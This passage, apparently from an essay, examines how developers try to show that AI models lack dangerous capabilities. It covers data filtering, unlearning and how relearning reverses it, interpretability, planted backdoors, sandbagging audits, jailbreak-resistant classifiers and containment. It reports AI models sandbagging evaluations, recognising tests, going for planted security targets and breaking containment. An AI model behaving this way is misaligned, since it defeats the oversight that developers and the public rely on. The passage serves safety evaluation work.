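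There is also no counterpart to fault coverage. The Delta-4 researchers injected thousands of faults, so they could estimate coverage to within a fraction of a percentage point. In the final auditing game, one demonstration per task recovered the hidden performance of both sandbagging models. If C is the probability that the method works on such a model, two successes out of two give a 95% lower bound of

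C² = 0.05, so C ≈ 22%.

Even this assumes that Cedar and Oak are representative of sandbagging models, although the same red team made both from the same original model. An engineer would also multiply the share of missed faults by the rate at which faults occur, but nobody knows how often models sandbag without being instructed to.

Another limit of planted abilities is that researchers must already know how to measure them. They therefore can't build a locked model to test whether elicitation would find a skill that no known method brings out.

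Evaluators can still borrow one safeguard from the reverser rig, where testers remove a safety check to confirm that their equipment would record a deployment. Before citing a model's failure as evidence of inability, evaluators can hide a comparable but harmless ability behind a password in a copy of the model, then have colleagues who don't know the password try to recover it. If the colleagues fail, and the same methods find no dangerous ability in the original, that is weak evidence that it has none.

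## Evidence from inside the model and from removing the capability

A language model's weights describe it completely, but nobody can work out from billions of numbers everything the model can do. Developers who want more evidence than a record of failed attempts to elicit a dangerous capability therefore look for substitutes for engineering analysis. They can control what the model learns, try to remove what it has learned, study its activations, or compare it with other models.

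### Knowledge the model never learned

Someone who has never seen the combination of a safe cannot recite it, however cleverly a burglar asks. Developers can make a similar argument about a model if they filter its training data, which means removing documents on a dangerous subject before training starts. The argument has three premises:

1. The filter removed every document that teaches the dangerous knowledge.
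2. The model could not work out the knowledge from the remaining documents.
3. Nobody supplies the knowledge afterwards.

If all three hold, the model lacks the knowledge whatever the prompt, including prompts no evaluator has tried.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list on hazardous biology, which was about 8% of the documents. They then trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of the remaining text. The filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

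On a standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test that rates each answer separately, so the model cannot compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

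The researchers then fine-tuned the models on texts about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing time if the attacker already had suitable data. Getting the data may be the greater obstacle, since the hazardous biology texts came from a project that cost over $200,000, and those were fairly harmless stand-ins for truly dangerous material.

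Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as other language models learn from text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with up to three billion parameters. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good on others. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model.

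The first premise is hard to satisfy because filters make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier from the *Deep Ignorance* project finds 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Out of a million hazardous documents, it would miss 20,000. Small leaks can matter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) mentions that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from short quotations in English documents.

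Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed one 7,000th of the computing power of the largest token-filtered model to predict medical text equally well. When they filtered whole documents, the unfiltered model needed about one 30th.

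The second premise is more plausible for facts than for skills. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. This is a problem for claims about cyberattacks, because finding a weakness in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or repair it. Filtering out that skill would probably also make the model a worse programmer.

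The third premise fails when someone puts the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given each paper's abstract. Supplying the information this way may not help an attacker much, since a person who can find the right paper can also read it. But an AI agent with a search tool could find the paper on its own, and a novice may need help understanding it.

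### Unlearning and relearning

Filtering requires training a new model. Unlearning instead changes a finished model to remove some of its knowledge and keep the rest. If the model has lost the knowledge, no prompt and no training on other subjects can bring it back. The premise is that a model that has stopped giving the right answers no longer contains them.

Studies from 2024 showed that this premise was false for the main methods of the time. One of these, RMU, disturbs the model's activations when it processes hazardous text. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, examined a model whose score on hazardous biology had fallen from 64.4% to 29.9% after RMU. They fine-tuned it on ten examples that did not contain the hazardous material, and its score rose to 61.6%. In terms of the measure used earlier for password-locked models,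 they recovered

(61.6 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) ≈ 92%

of the lost performance. They also restored the full score without changing any weights, by removing a particular pattern from the activations at each layer. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, likewise found that training on unrelated data could almost completely reverse unlearning.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948. If it were 1949, and the model had learned that instead, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols,

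I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on four fifths of them and asked about the rest. Learning when one event happened does not reveal the date of another, so if the model gets the remaining dates right, it must still have contained them after unlearning. This avoids a problem in Che and colleagues' experiments, which could not show whether fine-tuning had recovered old knowledge or taught it again.

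For facts that the models had learned in their original training, retraining the unlearned models brought accuracy back to at least 88% of the level that the original model reached after the same retraining. That percentage slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose that, after retraining, the original model scores 70% on four-option questions and the unlearned one scores 62%. The ratio is 89%, but a model that knew nothing would reach 25/70, or 36%, by guessing. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives 37/45, or 82%, so most of the knowledge would still have been recovered.

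Retraining a model on some unlearned facts can prove that others are still present, but failing to recover them does not prove that they are gone. Deeb and Roger explain that an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. They also found that two unlearning methods held up much better on invented birthdays that the researchers had only just taught the model. Tests on freshly taught facts can therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is.

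Later unlearning methods are better, but mostly against small attacks. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that, after retraining on 60 examples, a score for how well unlearning had worked was 0.64 with the new method and 0.37 with the older one it builds on. Retraining on 60 examples is a very weak attack compared with the 300 million tokens used in the filtering experiments. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still describes current methods as lacking robustness, for reasons that are poorly understood.

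Some of the strongest results come from training a new model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains a model with random weights to imitate one that has undergone unlearning. The new model copies the old one's outputs, so knowledge that never shows in those outputs is less likely to be passed on. According to O'Brien and colleagues, these experiments covered only models with up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps.

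*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with suppression during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with about one billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. A model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million, and one with filtering and RMU needed 0.15 million. The 2.09 million tokens are about twenty times what filtering alone required, but only about 1/10,000 of the model's original training text.

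These token counts are not comparable with those in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which includes learning its style and vocabulary, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of particular facts. A developer who cites such a figure should explain which of these abilities an attacker would need.

### A part that the developer can remove

Shilov and colleagues try to decide in advance where a model will store dangerous knowledge. They reserve a small part of the model for it, such as one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and a few other components. Training on documents labelled dangerous changes only the reserved part. The model processes documents labelled harmless with that part switched off, so it learns to work without it. Training on unlabelled documents can change any part of the model. After training, the developer sets the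 reserved weights to zero.

In one experiment, researchers removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker had to train the model on 92 million tokens to restore the lost performance, compared with 13 million after RMU. Strict filtering, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, also required 92 million. Labelling mistakes do less damage with this method than with filtering. In tests on English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the part of the model reserved for Spanish. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

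Setting the reserved weights to zero certainly removes whatever they contained. Experiments must still determine whether the rest of the model contains any knowledge of biology, and nobody has shown that the method works for models hundreds of times larger.

### What a look inside can rule out

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal representations. If researchers understood every process in a model and found none that could produce a dangerous answer, they would have something close to an engineer's analysis. That would require a complete account of the model, and current methods give only partial ones.

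Łucki and colleagues show how misleading a negative finding can be. They used the logit lens, which treats a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final output, to read answers to hazardous biology questions. On the original model, 66.2% of these answers were correct. After unlearning with RMU, only 31.8% were correct even at the best layer, which is not far above chance. Yet fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored the capability almost completely. Deeb and Roger explain that probes, simple programs that look for information in the activations, can miss information in the weights.

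A positive probe result can also mislead. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, but a probe could tell medical tokens from others almost as well as in an unfiltered model. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models had learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar text, which requires no medical knowledge.

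The same study shows how far researchers are from a complete inventory. To label medical text, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can try to describe. It provided about 16,000 features for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Another model wrote the descriptions, and the researchers discarded those that fit poorly, leaving 600 medical features. These were enough to find medical text. But if nobody finds a feature for nerve agents, for example, in such a catalogue, the feature may be in another layer, have the wrong description, or be spread over several others.

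Interpretability is therefore better at refuting an inability claim than at supporting one. If researchers can read the answer to a dangerous question from a model's activations, the developer can no longer argue that the model does not know it. Interpretability can also test parts of an argument, such as whether training on biology documents changes only the reserved weights. But O'Brien and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied how a model that never learned something differs internally from one that learned it and hides it.

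Even a complete account of the model would leave out the environment it runs in. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, points out that a model trained without a dangerous capability may still acquire it through external tools, such as online search.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a behaviour in it that no efficient test can find. No practical test can therefore clear every possible model regardless of who made it. To exclude planted behaviour, a developer also needs evidence about who had access to the training data and code. The proof covers only deliberate planting, and does not imply that ordinary training produces such behaviour or that an ordinary model's abilities are impossible to find.

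### Inference from other models

A developer can also argue that a new model probably lacks a capability because similar models lack it. Arguing from a stronger model to a weaker one is fairly safe. If a large model has failed a task after thorough elicitation, a smaller one trained on the same data will probably fail too. But new frontier models are usually stronger than their predecessors, so developers have to argue from weaker models to a stronger one, extending the trend in earlier scores to conclude that the new model will stay below the dangerous level. This assumes that the capability grows smoothly and that evaluators elicited it equally well each time.

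Trends across model sizes can change without warning. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, an attacker needed 0.39 million tokens to undo the suppression in a model with 113 million parameters, and 0.47 million in one about twice as large. Extending this trend to 521 million parameters gives about 0.6 million tokens, but the researchers measured 1.58 million. In this case the suppression was harder to undo than the trend predicted, but a dangerous capability could also grow faster than expected.

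The trend with model size also differs between kinds of model. Rathi and Radford found that as filtered models get larger, an attacker needs a smaller share of the original training effort to restore the missing knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues found that for protein models the share grows. Part of the difference may be due to training data, because Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount for every model size, whereas Rathi and Radford used more for larger models. A developer who had seen only one of these studies could easily have been wrong about the other kind of model.

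Scores that fit the trend are also some evidence against sandbagging. As Redwood Research describes, a model that underperforms on only a few tasks will have oddly low scores on them, while ordinary training is more likely to remove sandbagging that spans many tasks. But this helps only when evaluators know what score to expect. They wouldn't notice a model underperforming at an unfamiliar skill, such as manipulating its own activations to fool a probe.

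Trends are most useful for deciding what to investigate, but they cannot show that a capability is absent. A score far from the trend is a good reason to test again, and a score on the trend gives evaluators a reasonable prior.

### Which methods come closest to exclusion by design

Filtering comes closest to the isolation principle in nuclear weapons, because it keeps dangerous knowledge away from the model during training. The method of Shilov and colleagues resembles the removable core of early bombs. Both methods give developers a reason to expect that the model lacks the dangerous capability, and that reason doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests. However, developers have to infer from experiments that the knowledge is missing, while a crew could see that the core was out of the bomb.

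Unlearning is more like an inhibit, since the knowledge is often still there behind a barrier. An inhibit can be adequate if nobody can remove it, but ten unrelated examples were enough to remove this one. Interpretability corresponds to inspecting a machine, and trends correspond to knowing the record of similar machines, so neither is a barrier.

Inoperability, the principle behind the weaklink, has no good counterpart in AI models yet. Some researchers have tried to make models hard to retrain for harmful purposes. Deeb and Roger tested one such method with many training settings and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Even if tampering made a model useless, an attacker who had saved a copy of the file could start again.

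Developers can also combine barriers, as engineers do. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. The simplified table shows which attacks the models resisted.

| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology | largely resisted | not resisted | largely resisted |
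| Relevant text in the prompt | not resisted | resisted | resisted |
| Fine-tuning, then relevant text in the prompt | not resisted | not resisted | not resisted |

Each method covers a weakness of the other, but an attacker who has the weights can defeat them one at a time. Multiplying the two failure probabilities, as if the failures were independent accidents, would therefore greatly underestimate the chance that both fail. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers and not letting users fine-tune the model prevents users from carrying out fine-tuning attacks. The developer can also control which databases the model searches, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest reserving sensitive ones for trusted users. Filtering can then support a much stronger inability claim, as long as the servers are secure and users cannot supply the missing knowledge themselves.

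## Deciding when a capability cannot be ruled out

A developer who has filtered the training data, fine-tuned the model and found no dangerous capability still can't be certain that it is absent, and must decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. The decision depends on who carries the burden of proof. Under one rule, the developer adds safeguards once someone has shown that the model has the capability. Under another, the developer adds them unless someone has ruled the capability out. The rules conflict only when the evidence is mixed, in which case the second requires safeguards and the first does not.

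### Two rules for the same evidence

Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, L the harm to expect if it does and has no safeguards, e the share of that harm which safeguards would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards. Adding them is worthwhile if

p × e × L > C, or p > C/(e × L).

Suppose the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of it. They are then worth having if p is above 0.2%. If the harm were only ten times the cost, p would have to be above 20%. Waiting until somebody has shown the capability is like setting the threshold for p at perhaps 95%, while adding safeguards whenever the capability cannot be ruled out is like setting it at 5% or less. For catastrophic harm, the formula clearly favours the lower threshold, but nobody knows p or L with any precision, so people argue about the rules instead.

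The best argument for waiting is that no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. Every model, including harmless ones, would therefore fail a strict requirement to rule the ability out, and the requirement would not help anyone decide which models need care.

False alarms also do harm. Suppose ten in a million conversations seek help with a weapon, and a classifier (a program that sorts requests into permitted and forbidden ones) catches nine of them but also flags one in 1,000 innocent conversations. About 1,000 of its 1,009 alarms are then false. It mostly interrupts biologists and security engineers, whose work protects others. Safeguards also use computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company that adds this overhead to a harmless model loses ground to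 competitors that don't.

Some of the possible harms are irreversible, and common testing errors make a model look safer than it is. Safeguards also take time to build and debug, so a developer who waits for proof of a dangerous capability will start too late.

I think the most important argument concerns incentives, because the developer usually runs the tests. If safeguards are required only when a test demonstrates the capability, a broken tool or a short time limit saves the developer money. Requiring safeguards after an inconclusive test as well gives a developer who wants to avoid them a reason to test well. Aviation already puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which has to show that a thrust reverser will not deploy in flight.

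The International AI Safety Report calls this choice an "evidence dilemma" because early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence can mean neglecting a risk. A workable compromise is to ask whether a model is far enough below the capability threshold, instead of whether it certainly lacks the capability. Weak models can pass that test, and doubtful cases still get safeguards.

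### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy pairs capability thresholds with levels of protection. As of May 2025, a model needed the higher level if it had reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy such a weapon.

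Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company applied the rule. It had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 far enough below the threshold, although the model had improved on some proxy tasks. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed the stronger ASL-3 protections, and launched it with them while it continued the evaluation. The company wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and expected to improve them through use. It reserved the right to remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

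Anthropic did rule out that Opus 4 needed the next safety level, ASL-4. It therefore still relied on an inability argument, that the model lacked the dangerous capability, at the higher threshold, although the precaution had replaced that argument at the lower one.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks with a web browser and a terminal. The safety report, *ChatGPT agent*, treats the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who believed that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though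 the company could not be sure it was dangerous.

In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised the decision as an example for other developers. OpenAI's *GPT-5* reports the same treatment for the company's next main reasoning model. This kind of "High" label records a decision made under uncertainty, so it would be wrong to cite it as a finding that the model can help a novice build a weapon.

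OpenAI could not rely on safeguards for the gpt-oss models because it published their weights, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. A developer who cannot rule out a capability in such a model can only decide whether to publish it. OpenAI therefore had to rely on its finding that gpt-oss was below the High capability threshold.

### Astra, from doubt to a finding

OpenAI's highest level is "Critical". A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find unknown weaknesses in many well-defended, real critical systems and write working attacks on them without human intervention. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

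On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. The evidence was a few days old, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release, so OpenAI acted immediately. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its uses as an agent, including in training.

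Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) resolved the doubt, reporting that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, the evaluators built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test, Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported.

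Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control. The threshold refers to "many" systems, so OpenAI needed several such successes and some judgement, but it still reached a decision in under a month.

As a precaution, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, and it expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. In November 2026, the company cited the competitive disadvantage of a later pause as a reason for common standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes the company's proposal that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The first limit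 would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This would move the burden of proof from a model's release to its construction, but so far it is one company's proposal.

### One threshold reached and the next one not

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

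Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic reached the CB-2 conclusion largely because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying for CB-2. This is a reasonable form of inability argument because it is based on specific abilities that an expert must have and the model lacks. But any mistake in the assessment of Mythos 5.1 would carry over to Opus 5.5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says the company holds that earlier judgement "with some uncertainty".

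Anthropic reached the same conclusion in November for Claude Mythos 5.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Teams worked with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new or important an idea was.

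Mowshowitz agrees that this falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. This is a good question because, if nobody states the number in advance, each model can be slightly better than the last and the developer can always conclude that it is still below the threshold. A developer could avoid this by announcing before the exercise, for example, that any report scoring 6 out of 10 for feasibility would count as crossing it.

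The same post disputes another of Anthropic's conclusions, about AI speeding up AI research. One sign of danger would be AI doubling the pace of the company's development, and Anthropic's measures for Opus 5.5 did not show a sustained doubling. In November METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. That estimate concerned a different internal model, which Mowshowitz considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2.

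If it applies, the conclusion depends on whether the rule requires showing a doubling or ruling one out. An estimate of 1.9 with a range that extends to 3 does neither.

Anthropic had begun to move away from such yes-or-no decisions before it made these assessments. According to hugobowne's *Section 2*, an online summary of one of Anthropic's earlier reports, the version of the policy that the company adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. This approach suits evidence that accumulates gradually, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the company has obliged itself to act. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also updates the thresholds for automated AI research and for new weapons, so readers comparing models over time have to check that the standard is the same.

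### Margins, early warnings and repeated tests

Even a correct assessment can become outdated as users find better prompts and connect better tools. OpenAI acknowledges that eliciting a frontier model's capabilities once is likely to give only a lower bound on what people could later do with it. A safety margin is meant to cover the difference between this measured level and later capabilities.

Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could solve 60% of a set of tasks. The developer expects that outsiders might elicit 10 points more than its own evaluators did, that better tools will add 2 points a month, and that the measurement could be 4 points too low by chance. The next assessment is in six months. The highest score that still leaves enough room is

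60 − 10 − (6 × 2) − 4 = 34%.

A model that scores 40% may be harmless today, but its score is within the safety margin. Testing every three months instead would raise the limit to 40%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls for such margins because dangerous capabilities could emerge unexpectedly. It also calls for developers to choose the safeguards for each threshold in advance, and to commit to pausing if they cannot put them in place.

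Google sets an early-warning threshold below the level of dangerous capability that calls for stronger safeguards. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, although Google judged that it had not reached the higher level. Google took this as a sign that a model might reach that level soon, and sped up its work on safeguards. An early warning lets a developer prepare without claiming that the capability is either present or absent.

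According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed, under European rules, to consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new connections to other software increase the risk.

These methods depend on guesses about how large the errors are. New software around GPT-4 Turbo raised its score on buffer overflows by 66 percentage points, which would have used up the whole margin in the example above. Repeated tests help only if the developer can still act on the results, so they offer little protection once the weights are public.

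Anthropic also uses "safety margin" to mean how much its classifiers block beyond what is clearly dangerous. It chose a wider margin for Claude Fable 5.1, the publicly available version of Mythos 5.1, and accepted that this would stop some harmless requests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), its successor Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If so, many of the earlier false alarms were avoidable. But fewer blocks could also mean that the classifiers miss more misuse, and only tests with real attempts at misuse can distinguish the two explanations.

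### Whether the published results support the conclusions

More than 100 people from universities, governments and AI companies in 13 countries contributed to a statement of research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They agreed that current tests are in general not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that established methods cannot provide high confidence about the worst that a model could do. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so people inside the companies that build these models share this view.

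*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay from June 2025, applies the point to the reports of these three companies. Its main objection is that the companies usually don't explain why their models' results, which often look strong, indicate safety, and rarely state which result would have changed their minds. The essay also criticises the elicitation, because evaluators sometimes gave a model only one attempt or withheld useful tools, and points to outside evaluators who got better performance.

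Other reviewers found similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares companies' reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests, and recommends more transparency where reporting is still limited. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, a figure needed to calculate whether a margin is wide enough.

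Redwood Research objects on more technical grounds. It considers the current tests for covert abilities, such as evading a monitor, weak because models probably recognise the tests, evaluators may not elicit full performance, and the models might be sandbagging. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

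The companies have some good replies. Anthropic withholds details of how an attack might proceed to avoid encouraging one, which is hard to criticise in biology. Its August risk report lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Stelling and colleagues add that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that they assessed companies' written commitments, not their practices.

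Precautionary safeguards address another part of the criticism, because a company that treats a model as dangerous no longer needs to convince readers that the model is harmless. The criticism still applies at the next threshold, where the company claims that the model lacks the capability and where the harm would be greater. Secrecy does not fully explain the gaps in what companies publish. A company can withhold the name of a pathogen and still publish how many attempts the model had, how well experts did on the same tasks, and what score would have changed the company's decision.

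### A "shall not" requirement on the deployed system

When an inability argument fails, the developer has to defend a claim about the service instead of the model. For example, "the model cannot help a novice make a weapon" becomes "the service shall not help a novice make a weapon". Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with the same capabilities, but Fable has stricter safeguards for the public, and vetted users can apply for Mythos, so any claim that Fable is safer is a claim about its safeguards.

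OpenAI states two such requirements for Astra. The safeguards must prevent malicious users from using the model to attack well-defended systems, and they must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes without authorisation. These prohibitions cover a particular service, whose operator can log activity, close accounts and switch the model off. They are narrower than a claim about everything anyone could do with the weights, and so easier to support.

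The safeguards then act as inhibits. The model refuses, classifiers check requests and answers, and slower programs search old conversations for misuse. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 41% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a classifier stopped 99% of the requests Astra failed to refuse, independently of the refusals, about one forbidden request in 1,200 would get past both. But a jailbreak that gets past the model may well get past a classifier built on a similar model. If the classifier missed one in ten of the requests Astra failed to refuse, about one forbidden request in 120 would get past both.

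Robustness testing also becomes possible again, because testers can try to provoke a forbidden behaviour under stated conditions. Anthropic pays outsiders who find universal jailbreaks, which reliably defeat the safeguards across many questions. By the launch of Opus 4, this and other testing had found a small number of potentially effective universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic had found remedies for them. It aims to strengthen its classifiers against new ones within days to weeks. As with any repaired system, the fact that a classifier now stops the known jailbreaks is little evidence that it would stop those nobody has tried.

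For the second requirement, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none. How reassuring this is depends on the number of tests. Even with 100 tests, the 95% upper bound on Astra's rate would be about 3%, and that bound would apply only if Astra had not recognised the situation as artificial.

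The service must also remain useful. If it refused every question about viruses, it would satisfy the prohibition but be useless to vaccine researchers, just as a thrust reverser welded shut would be useless on a runway. Anthropic therefore exempts vetted organisations from some of the blocking but continues to monitor them. An attacker who can pass as a researcher could exploit these exemptions, so the vetting is another barrier that has to be tested.

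The prohibitions must also cover development, because containment failed during model tests in several incidents in 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that sandboxing, which means running a model in an isolated environment, is not enough on its own. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release, and it has introduced safety cases. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

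All of this assumes that the weights stay where they are. Anthropic has more than 100 security controls for Opus 4, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one gigabyte an hour, the company would have about six weeks to notice someone copying them out. An inspector can check this limit, like an extra lock on a reverser, without knowing anything about the model's abilities.

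Even so, safeguards still depend on some claims about what the model can do. A monitor fails if the model can deceive it, and a sandbox fails if the model can find a flaw in it. The AI Security Institute expects that safety cases for highly capable systems will have to address models that sandbag in evaluations or actively try to subvert their safeguards. The developer then has to show either that the model would not try to defeat the safeguards or that it could not, and showing that it could not requires another inability argument.
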